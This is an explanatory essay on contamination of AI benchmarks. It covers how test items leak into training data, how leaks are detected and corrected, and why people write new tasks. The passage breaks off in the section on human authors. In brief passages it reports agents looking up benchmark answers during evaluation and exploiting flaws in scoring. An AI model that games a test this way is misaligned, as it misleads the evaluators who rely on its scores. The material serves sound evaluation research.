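# Designing AI benchmark tasks that models have not seen before

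## What contamination is, and what makes a task new to a model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems. A model answers each problem with a number and earns a point if the number matches the known answer. People care about the score mainly as evidence of how well the model will solve other problems it will be given later, whose answers aren't already known.

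### What a score is evidence for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. It borrows the term "construct validity" from psychology for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability in question. A benchmark works like an opinion poll in that a model that solves 60% of a fair sample should solve about 60% of similar problems elsewhere. Bolder claims need more support, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues, but even this modest claim fails if the model saw the sample in advance.

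Researchers used to guard against contamination by splitting the data in two, training models on one part and ranking them on the other. That separation is now hard to enforce. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that models now train on huge crawls of the web, so the people who test a model neither know nor control what it has seen. Benchmarks are on the web too, and according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new one soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets.

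Contamination is the exposure of a model, before or during a test, to the test's tasks, answers or close variants. Memorisation is answering from stored training content without working the answer out. Contamination does not always lead to memorisation, because a model can be trained on a question and retain nothing useful from it. Memorisation does not have to be word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of theory, cites evidence that models can assemble a memory from passages that only partly overlap.

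Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of the tasks of some type without having seen them, and a fraction c of the test has leaked. If the model gets every leaked item right and the leak is unrelated to difficulty, its expected score is c + (1 − c)p. When p is 60% and c is 30%, the expected score is 72%, which is higher than that of a better model that solves 70% of the tasks and has seen none of them. The leak adds c(1 − p) to the expected score, so it helps weak models most.

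The 72% score alone doesn't show whether the benchmark was contaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. Judging a model is harder still, because the examiner usually can't inspect its training data.

### The ways a model can meet a question early

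Suppose a benchmark of everyday reasoning contains this invented question. A cold store is at −21 °C when its power fails at 02:10, and it then warms by 1.5 °C an hour. Its alarm sounds at −12 °C. When does the alarm sound? The store has to warm by 9 °C, which takes six hours, so the answer is 08:10.

The simplest kind of exposure is when the training data contains the exact item with its answer, such as a file with both the question and "08:10". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found evidence of this in tests of four base models, which have only been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Each model was given some solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test, with reference answers that appeared nowhere in its input. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K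 and 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in one of those problems it repeated a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much such exposure adds to a score. Singh wrote 2,048 new groups of tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary private fact, and trained paired versions of two models so that each fact was in the training data of exactly one version in each pair. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. These figures are specific to Singh's training set-up, so they can't be subtracted from a commercial model's score to correct for exposure. The results do show that a model can still often get a question wrong after training on its answer many times (here, each record was repeated 32 times).

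A model that has seen the cold-store question but not its answer still has to do the subtraction and the division. Researchers disagree on whether this counts as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test example, and they generally exclude questions leaked without answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) includes them as a milder form, "input contamination". The broader definition is safer for a benchmark designer, because a developer who has the questions can have a strong model answer them and train the next model on those answers.

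A paraphrase or translation is harder to spot. A Spanish exercise book might describe a fish freezer with the same temperatures, rate of warming and hour of failure. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such texts semantic duplicates, meaning that the wording differs but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data is public, and found duplicates for 76% of a set of competition programming problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The MBPP result is not very surprising, since one of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which any programming course might cover. It is more worrying that accuracy on a reasoning test rose by 10 to 11 points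 on items whose duplicates were not in the training data, when they mixed in duplicates of other items from the test at roughly the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 in 10,000. Such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests in their experiments, although the comparison for this test was weak because the model scored near chance on the related one anyway.

The question may also have stayed private while its source was public. Its author may have taken the numbers from an inspector's report on a real power failure, which mentions that the alarm went off at 08:10. Angulo and colleagues describe a private benchmark in clinical genomics that was built from published case reports. The benchmark never leaked, but a model trained on the reports can recall the associations. A forecasting question has the same problem if the outcome was known before the model's training cut-off,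 the date after which nothing entered its training data. If the benchmark asked whether a court would hold the owner liable for the spoiled stock, and the court ruled before that date, the model could recall the ruling instead of forecasting it.

Whether a source document spoils a test depends on what the tester wants to claim. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. If a model has read the inspector's report, that is a problem for a tester who wants to know whether it can reason about rates, but not for one who wants to know which facts it holds.

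Training can also give a model practice on similar tasks. The data may hold ten thousand problems about draining tanks and heating ovens, but not the cold-store question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinct from contamination. It still distorts comparisons between models. Among 53 base models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computation, by 7 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The gap disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same additional practice on the task. Palavalli and colleagues, working with GPT-2 Large, a small and now very old model, found that fresh examples from the same dataset often helped about as much as the test examples themselves. Angulo and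 colleagues call this contamination because heavy practice changes what a score measures. It seems clearer to reserve that word for the test's own tasks, answers and close variants, and to describe a well-practised format as no longer novel.

The last route to contamination is through web searches during the test. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, might search for the cold-store question and find a homework forum where somebody has posted the answer, 08:10. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on six sets of medical questions. On one of the older sets, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got more than 95% of those right. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report much lower rates from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agents searched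 for solutions in at least 0.3% of runs on a set of hacking challenges, and looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without learning the answer. A training cut-off doesn't prevent solution contamination, because an agent can find pages published after that date.

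### New, hard, obscure and reworded

A task's novelty is the degree to which a particular model cannot solve it by recalling or lightly adapting what it trained on. The cold-store question may be new to a model with a training cut-off in March but not to its successor with a cut-off in September. Novelty also depends on the model's tools, since a search engine may let the March model find a forum page that it could not find otherwise.

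François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to a system from the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. The distinction matters because an engineer who has studied a benchmark can prepare a system for it without exposing the system to any of its items. Human intelligence tests rest on the assumption that people don't practise for them, but AI developers do prepare their systems for benchmarks, and they can study a public benchmark to decide what to prepare for.

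Difficulty is a different property from novelty. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard even for specialists, yet ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 35% of the main set, including the answers. Easy changes to familiar tasks, meanwhile, can make strong models fail. MaxxBench slightly alters the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks, for instance by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 such tasks, and its score fell from 84% on the originals to 68% on the altered versions. Some of that drop may come from alterations that made a task harder for anyone, but asking for lowercase filenames adds little difficulty.

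Obscurity does not help much either, because a model that trained on the one forgotten report containing a fact may know it. A fact that appears nowhere is certainly new, but a model has no way to work it out. Singh's private facts were designed to be like this, and models that had not seen them picked the right one of four options about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A useful task therefore has to be both new and solvable from the information the model is given.

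Rewording a task doesn't change the work needed to solve it. In Singh's experiment, almost all of the advantage from exposure remained after paraphrasing, at 3 to 10 points, and 3 to 6 points remained after a deeper restructuring of the task. Changing the alarm threshold from −12 °C to −15 °C also changes the answer, from 08:10 to 06:10. But the method is the same, so enough practice on constant rates is all a model needs to solve it. If the alarm sounds only after the store has spent an hour above −15 °C *and* a guard has switched it on at 09:00, the model also has to notice which condition is met last. How much a designer should change depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. New numbers are enough to support the claim that a model "can do arithmetic of this type".

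### A high score, a low score and a leak

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and it no longer separates them. This can happen because models really can solve nearly every task of a given type, in which case p in the formula above is close to 1 and a leak can barely raise the score. A leak can also produce the same high score. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval, but only 4% when the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong. The 4% is a lower bound, because the model may have been able to solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. On the average over 20 benchmarks, the same correction moved the model from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points.

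A low score does not show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Wang and colleagues' agent got about 25% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately very hard test, yet on nearly half of them its searches had turned up pages connected with benchmarks, and in a few cases the answer itself. By the formula, a model that can solve 5% of the tasks and has seen 20% of them will score 24%, which a reader may well take for the first sign of real ability. A leaked benchmark needs new tasks, but they don't have to be harder than the old ones, as they do when models have mastered the benchmark.

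### What rides on the scores, and what a designer has to decide

Researchers use benchmark scores to decide which ideas to pursue, and company heads quote them to shareholders. Hamin and Edelman write that evaluations inform decisions about real-world use, and Angulo and colleagues note that some of those decisions concern patients and defendants. Developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before they decide on a release and its safeguards. If one of these tests leaks into the training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is. If the leaked test instead measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, the model may look safe only because it was trained on the test, which is probably the worse error.

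Bean and colleagues advise designers to build in tests that detect contamination, keep back a set of items for later use, and check whether the source material or anything similar is already in common training data. For GSM8K, they would have added held-out items and a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a file as test material. They expect leaks even when developers act in good faith. Their advice is sound, but it covers only what a model saw before the test, not answers that an agent looks up during it.

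A designer must first decide whether an existing benchmark is still clean enough to use. If it isn't, new tasks can come from several sources. People can write them, though this is slow and somewhat expensive. Recent events supply facts that a model cannot have read, at least until the next training run, and unsolved problems have no answer to leak. A program can generate new instances at almost no cost, but they all follow one template. The designer must then decide who may see the tasks. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, but Angulo and colleagues stress that it doesn't stop a model from training on the source documents or practicing the format. New tasks also need checking for fairness and correct scoring, since a new question with a wrong answer key is worse than one that models may have already seen. The ARC-AGI tests, a series of abstract puzzles that began in 2019, have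 run into most of these problems in turn. A designer today must also decide how much of the writing to give to models, and when to retire the benchmark.

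## How to find out whether a benchmark has leaked

Before reusing a benchmark, a designer has to find out whether the models under test have seen it. The available checks depend on the designer's access to each model. A developer can search its own training data. Anyone who downloads an open model can measure the probability it assigns to a piece of text. A customer of a commercial model often gets only its answers, but those are sometimes enough, because the model may recite something it could not have worked out.

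### Searching the training data

The usual method is to break each test item into overlapping runs of words and search the training data for the same runs. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers still use that length. In the cold-store question, the first run would be "A cold store is at −21 °C when its power fails at 02:10", and the next would start at "cold". Two texts rarely share 13 words in a row by chance, so a match usually means they have a common origin.

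Researchers who hold the training data can also delete leaked items and retrain. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used the 13-word search to check whether leaked items explained why one way of selecting training text gave better scores than random selection. On nine of its twelve test tasks, under 0.3% of the items matched. The paper scored the models again without the matching items, then deleted every matching row from the training data, about 800,000 out of 630 million, and trained new models from scratch. The selection method still gave better scores in both tests. The paper concludes that a model trained on the cleaned data cannot have memorised the items, which is right for word-for-word copies but not for reworded ones.

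Rewording defeats the 13-word search because changing one word breaks all 13 runs that contain it. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded copies of test problems throughout the training data of Olmo 3. They then ran several developers' filters on the confirmed pairs of test problem and copy. The 13-word search removed 6.1% of the pairs for competition programming problems and 0.1% of those for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Together, the filters removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

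Looser searches find leaked items that exact searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool for very large collections of text, accepts near matches as well as exact ones. It lists 36 benchmark items that only the looser search flagged, and a manual check confirmed that several were the same content in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning. They used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and used a second model to check whether the closest pairs were duplicates. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), 60% to 85% were real duplicates. Turning the texts into numbers alone took two days on eight high-end processors, and this covered only 1% of the pretraining data plus all the data from later training. The second model also missed nearly a third of one type of duplicate, so their counts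 are minimums.

Filtering can miss even exact copies. Olmo's developers had filtered their training data, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the training sets. The developers have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because Olmo's training data was public, unlike that of the leading commercial models.

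A model trained on a translation of a test can keep much of the benefit of having seen the original, even though the two versions share no words. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on English material for the multiple-choice test MMLU, and added Arabic translations of the test questions in growing amounts. They then gave the models the original English test. Mistral 7B's score rose from 57.7% with no Arabic questions to 69.0% with all of them, and Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 33.2% to 43.1%. Gemma 3 1B gained about 6 points and Qwen3 1.7B about 3. Some of these gains may come from extra practice, since models given more Arabic questions also got more training overall. The effect was less regular on a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, where Mistral's score collapsed after training on all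 the translated questions.

### Reading the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probabilities of the text in the training data. Membership inference uses these probabilities to guess whether a text was in that data. A common measure, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the least expected tokens in an item. New text nearly always contains a few tokens that are hard to predict, such as the time 02:10 in the cold-store question. If even those tokens get high probabilities, the text may well have been in the training data. Min-K%++ refines the measure by adjusting for how uncertain the model's prediction was at each token.

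But plain, predictable prose also gets high probabilities, so one item's score is weak evidence. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, using a model trained on known numbers of copies of MMLU questions. When comparing a question from the training data with one that was not in it, Min-K%++ ranked the training question higher 56% of the time if it had appeared once, 79% if it had appeared 16 times, and practically 100% if it had appeared 64 or more times. Guessing would give 50%. Membership inference can therefore detect a benchmark that appears many times in the training data, but it will probably miss one that appears only once.

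Testing many items together helps, at least in principle. LLM Dataset Inference computes several measures of how familiar each item is to the model, both for the suspect items and for a reference set that the model has certainly not seen. It then tests whether the suspect items are more familiar as a group. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are alike in every other way, and benchmark designers seldom have such a reference set.

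Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two others on 25 models, mostly ones whose training data they knew. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Dataset inference got 28 of 32 right on Pythia, an older family of research models with simple training. It did worse on OLMo 2, a more modern open model, where it flagged the training questions of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, a reading test. Of these, the model had trained only on GSM8K's. The false flags probably arose because the training questions of MMLU and DROP differ in style or difficulty from their test questions, which served as the reference set.

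The second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a small model to write the reference set, so an existing one isn't needed. When the small model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, about the size of an ordinary benchmark, its text was easy to distinguish from the real documents, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With nearly all the data, 23 were correct. The third method, CoDeC, shows the model one item from the benchmark and checks whether this makes another item easier to predict. The first item should help if the material is unfamiliar, but make little difference or even hurt if the model knows the material well. CoDeC gave training and test questions from the same source nearly identical scores, so it cannot show which of them leaked. Zarzecki and colleagues still think it is useful for comparing many models on one benchmark and finding outliers.

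On the OLMo 2 models, all three methods did worse than an auditor who always answered "clean" would have done. The models had not trained on the questions in 15 of the 18 cases, so that auditor would have got 15 right. The methods got 12, 13 and 9.

A different test uses the order of the items, and its false alarm rate is known in advance. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, started from the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. The tester joins the items into one long text, computes its log probability in the published order, and does the same for m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles score higher than the published order, then

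p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If the model gives none of 99 shuffled orders a higher probability than the published order, p is 1/100. A model that has not seen the file would produce such a result about once in a hundred tests. Smaller p-values need many more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a version that needs less computation. It splits the file into blocks, subtracts the average log probability of each block's shuffled orders from the log probability of its published order, and tests whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

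They checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test gave near-zero p-values for every set that appeared ten or more times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to open models of about 7 billion parameters and found a significant preference for the published order of several multilingual datasets in Llama 2, Mistral and the instruction-tuned Gemma.

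The order test works only if the model trained on a stretch of the file in its original order. It misses leaks where a developer shuffled the questions before training, or where the model saw them discussed one at a time on a forum. It also needs log probabilities for long texts, which many commercial services do not supply. Current training methods cause further problems for any test that relies on probabilities. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that even a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, weakened the signal for all ten detection methods tested.

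### Asking the model for the missing part

A tester who can see only a model's answers can hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. The hidden part must be impossible to deduce from the rest. Suppose the cold-store question has four options and the tester shows only 07:10, 08:10 and 09:40. A model can calculate the correct answer, 08:10, but it can't calculate which other wrong time the author chose. A model that supplies 11:25, the actual fourth option, has almost certainly seen the item. If the fourth option were 20:10, supplying it would be much weaker evidence, because a model could guess that the author would include an answer that confuses morning with evening.

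Abbas and colleagues used a version of this test on their models. They shuffled the options, hid a wrong one, and checked the text the model supplied and whether it named the original position of the answer. After training on Arabic translations, the models recovered almost none of the hidden English text. Llama named the original position 64% of the time at half exposure, compared with 25% by chance, but no other model showed such a clear and lasting sign. Min-K%++ did no better than guessing on any of the four models. The probes therefore mostly failed to detect exposure that accompanied gains of 3 to 11 points.

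They also asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often the three answers agreed. Agreement rose sharply in some models, from 9% to 80% for Qwen at half exposure. In Mistral, which had gained the most points, it rose only from 24% to 31%. High agreement does not prove exposure either, since a model that knows the subject will also give the same answer in all three languages.

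Models that reason at length before answering pose another difficulty, because a memorised answer can look like the result of a real calculation. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes making the model answer immediately, without reasoning, on both the benchmark and comparable reference questions. If the model does well on the benchmark but its score drops sharply on the reference questions, it was probably recalling the benchmark's answers. The result depends on how comparable the reference questions are, since a strong model can do easy calculations without writing out the steps.

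### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) is the best-documented example of detecting a leak from models' answers alone. It also reported faulty tests in many of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the original repair. The reports, code, tests and repairs are all public.

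OpenAI first became suspicious of its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description never asks for, so a programmer who did only what the description asked would fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning nevertheless mentioned the parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and included a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had learned the contents of the release notes. A model could learn this from text about later versions of Django without seeing the benchmark.

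The company then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, after giving it the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns, in which it could change its instructions and questions and even write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 might have revealed the answers in its own prompts, so a second judge checked the strong cases for this. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

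It published one example for each model, and they are not equally convincing.

- **GPT-5.2** received a task identifier and a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It named the right file, class and method and wrote the new condition, which also covers a missing password. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch. The condition is the same, but the model placed it before a step that looks for the username elsewhere, while the human repair placed it after that step. The password is the more telling detail, since the hint did not mention one.
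- **Claude Opus 4.5** received an identifier and a short description of a problem in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and method and quoted a code comment and the four lines below it word for word. These were lines that the repair *deleted*, so they had been in Astropy's public code before the repair. Quoting them shows that the model knew the project, but not that it had seen the benchmark.
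- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier, which consists of Django's name and a number. It described the bug, in which a username check let through a trailing line break, and gave the correct file, the new code and the line numbers. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having trained on the repair or the benchmark.

OpenAI concluded that all the leading models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Using the same procedure, it found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark that it recommended for the time being, and no model produced a complete gold patch there. The analysis does not include a count of strong cases among the 500 Verified tasks. It also does not estimate how many points the exposure added to scores,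 which someone comparing two models would want to know.

### Estimating how much exposure adds

A model can have access to an answer without needing it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, describes a check of BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. The check flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 right, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

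For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how memorization affected SWE-bench scores without rerunning the benchmark. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on the model's system card, an auditing model compared each solution with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory. The auditor looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. Anthropic then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser cut-offs for suspicious solutions, and Mythos Preview kept its lead at all of them. This supports the ranking more than the score itself, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those removed.

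A more direct approach is to write new items that match the old ones and compare the scores. In 2024, Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of human-written grade-school math problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

Anthropic used the same idea for CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to Bowne-Anderson's notes, the company found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in its training data, so it changed 100 questions or charts by hand while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored slightly higher on the changed versions. A hundred items are too few to rule out that the leak raised scores by a few points, but a large effect is unlikely. Many images from another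 benchmark, MMMU-Pro, were also in Anthropic's training data, but the company could not make equally difficult variants and left that benchmark out of its report.

The weak point of a matched set is the match. Take an invented case in which a model scores 85% on the old items and 78% on new ones. The gap is 7 points, but the new items may simply be harder. To check this, the designer tests a second model that cannot have seen the old items, perhaps because its training ended before they appeared. It scores 70% on the old items and 68% on the new. The new set seems to be about 2 points harder, which leaves

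(85 − 78) − (70 − 68) = 5 points

for exposure. Without the leak, the first model would have scored about 80% on the old items. If it gets every leaked item right, the formula from the previous section, in which a leak of a fraction c adds c(1 − p), implies that about a quarter of the items leaked.

This 5-point figure is less certain than it looks. If each set has 1,000 items, each of the four scores has a standard error of between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the final figure and a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, which just includes zero. Comparing the two models item by item can narrow the interval, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.4, the interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. With only 250 items in each set, it would be twice as wide.

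The calculation also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If it instead changes their odds of success by the same factor, the estimate is 5.4. The choice of assumption makes little difference here but matters more when one of the models scores near 100%. A single comparison model is also weak evidence of difficulty, so several would be better.

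A more serious problem is that exposure can also raise scores on the new items. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Someone who used the second half as a matched new set would have found no gap, even though the training had added 20 points. Subtracting the score on new items from the score on old ones therefore measures only the advantage specific to the old items. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a different benchmark from the same field, to see whether the gains carry over.

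Singh's *LeakScale* (September 2026), the experiment with private facts from the previous section, avoids the matching problem by using the same tasks on both sides of the comparison. Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, and the private fact is which of four candidates belongs there. Singh ran each task's code with all four candidates beforehand and kept the task only if the correct value passed all the hidden checks and each wrong value failed at least a quarter of them. Each model had two copies, and only one was trained on any given fact.

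The effect of exposure is the average difference between the two copies' accuracy on the same task. This cancels out the task's difficulty and, because both copies had the same amount of training, the benefit of general practice. Exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from about 25%, the guessing rate, to 28.1% on the database tasks and 31.9% on the Python tasks. Gemma 4 31B reached 35.7% and 29.2%, gaining over three times as much as Mistral on the database tasks but less on the Python tasks. Singh trained each copy only once, so the published error margins, about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, don't include variation between training runs.

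LeakScale measures leaks that Singh created. In the spiking method (May 2026), Wei and colleagues try to correct the score of a model that has met a real one. The developer deliberately adds some test items to the training data, each a known number of times, and keeps others out. After training, the developer knows which of these items the model has seen, and can use them to turn a raw measure such as Min-K%++ into a probability that the model has memorised any given item. A second predictor estimates the chance that the model would have got the item right without exposure. Wei and colleagues base this one on how confident a different model is in the correct answer. If q is the first probability, r is the second and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each item contributes

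q × r + (1 − q) × y

to the corrected score. A correct answer that is 90% likely to come from memory, on an item the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time, counts as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 of a point instead of a full point.

Wei and colleagues tested this in simulation with two 8-billion-parameter models. The models were trained identically, except that one also saw test items, so the other's score showed what the first should have scored. For each situation, they drew 1,000 simulated tests of 500 items, with 30% of the items exposed. The table gives the typical error in the MMLU score, in percentage points.

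| Exposed items | Copies in training | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when leakage is heavy and random. It does harm when only the easy items leaked, because the model would have got most of those right anyway, so the method subtracts too much from the score. Developers usually won't know which row of the table applies.

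Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the memorisation predictor. It also worked fairly well when Wei and colleagues calibrated it on planted Wikipedia passages instead of test questions. The second predictor needs several hundred items. Without it, a developer can still give less weight to items that the model has probably memorised, which reduced the error for heavy random leaks from 13.1 points to 6.4. All of these tests used exact copies, so they do not show whether the method can correct for paraphrases or translations. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer may not want to publish a lower score.

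### What a negative result shows

When a check finds no leak, how much the designer learns depends on how often the check catches real leaks. Suppose a designer thinks a benchmark is as likely to have leaked as not, and uses a check that catches 30% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of benchmarks that haven't leaked. After a negative result, the probability of a leak is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or 42%, which is only slightly lower than the 50% the designer started with.

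Testing a method on a known leak is the best way to find out how sensitive it is. Zarzecki and colleagues applied dataset inference to open models from several commercial developers. It flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3 for GSM8K's training questions, so they inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on those questions. The inference has some support, because the method did flag the same questions in all three sizes of OLMo 2, which had trained on them. But it also missed the training questions of a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models they tested, so a negative result on that benchmark would be almost no evidence that a model had not trained on its questions.

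Each method can also miss leaks. A 13-word search that finds no matches rules out exact copies only in the data searched, which may not include later stages of training. A model that fails to complete a hidden option may have learned the answer without the wording, or may decline to recite it. When a matched set of new items shows no gap in scores, a leak may still have had an effect smaller than the margin of error, or may have raised scores on the new items too. Using several methods helps if they look for different things, but not if they all depend on the original wording. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that no statistical test can yet replace a developer's open disclosure of the training data.

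*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, recommends that an audit record what kind of leak the auditors looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated their method and how often it gives false alarms. It should also record the time between the benchmark's publication and the model's training cut-off. A clean result holds only for the model the auditors tested, and the next web crawl may pick up the benchmark, so the designer has to repeat the check for each new model.

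## Having people write the tasks

The most direct way to replace the tasks in a leaked benchmark is to ask people to write new ones. This is slow and expensive, and the writers make mistakes, but designers still do it. The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles set up a studio of game designers to write new tasks.

### Why people can write what a model has not seen

The usual argument for having people write the tasks rests on three claims, each roughly true but with exceptions that matter to a designer. First, a model bases the tasks it writes on its training, so they probably resemble something that it and similar models have already learned. Second, people have unpublished knowledge and experience. Third, a person can confirm that another person could solve the task, so a model's failure points to a weakness in the model rather than a broken question.

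Models can combine what they learned in ways that nobody has written down. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a lecture on AI in mathematics by Yang-Hui He (2026), gives the example of a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A model disproved it with methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems didn't usually use. But a person, Paul Erdős, had asked the question, and models have a weaker record at asking questions. Yang-Hui He and other mathematicians proposed a test for conjectures made by AI. The machine must produce the conjecture without human steering, it must be concrete enough to state, and mathematicians must find it interesting enough to work on. According to Yang-Hui He, no major conjecture has passed so far. A benchmark task can be much more modest than a major conjecture, so this record supports using human authors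 mainly for the most original tasks.

The claim about unpublished knowledge has better support. A refrigeration engineer might know that a certain cold-store alarm restarts its timer whenever the power flickers, although no manual mentions it. Mathematicians have knowledge like this too. Soohak is a benchmark of 439 math problems that 64 mathematicians wrote without AI help. Contributors whom Son, Kim and colleagues interviewed for *Soohak* (2026) often described relying on "folklore", meaning reasoning that a professional could work out but that nobody has published as a theorem. Another source is unfinished or specialised research. In Wadham College's *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* (2025), Demosthenes Patramanis, a philosophy lecturer who wrote two questions for the exam, says that one of them grew out of his doctoral work on Plato.

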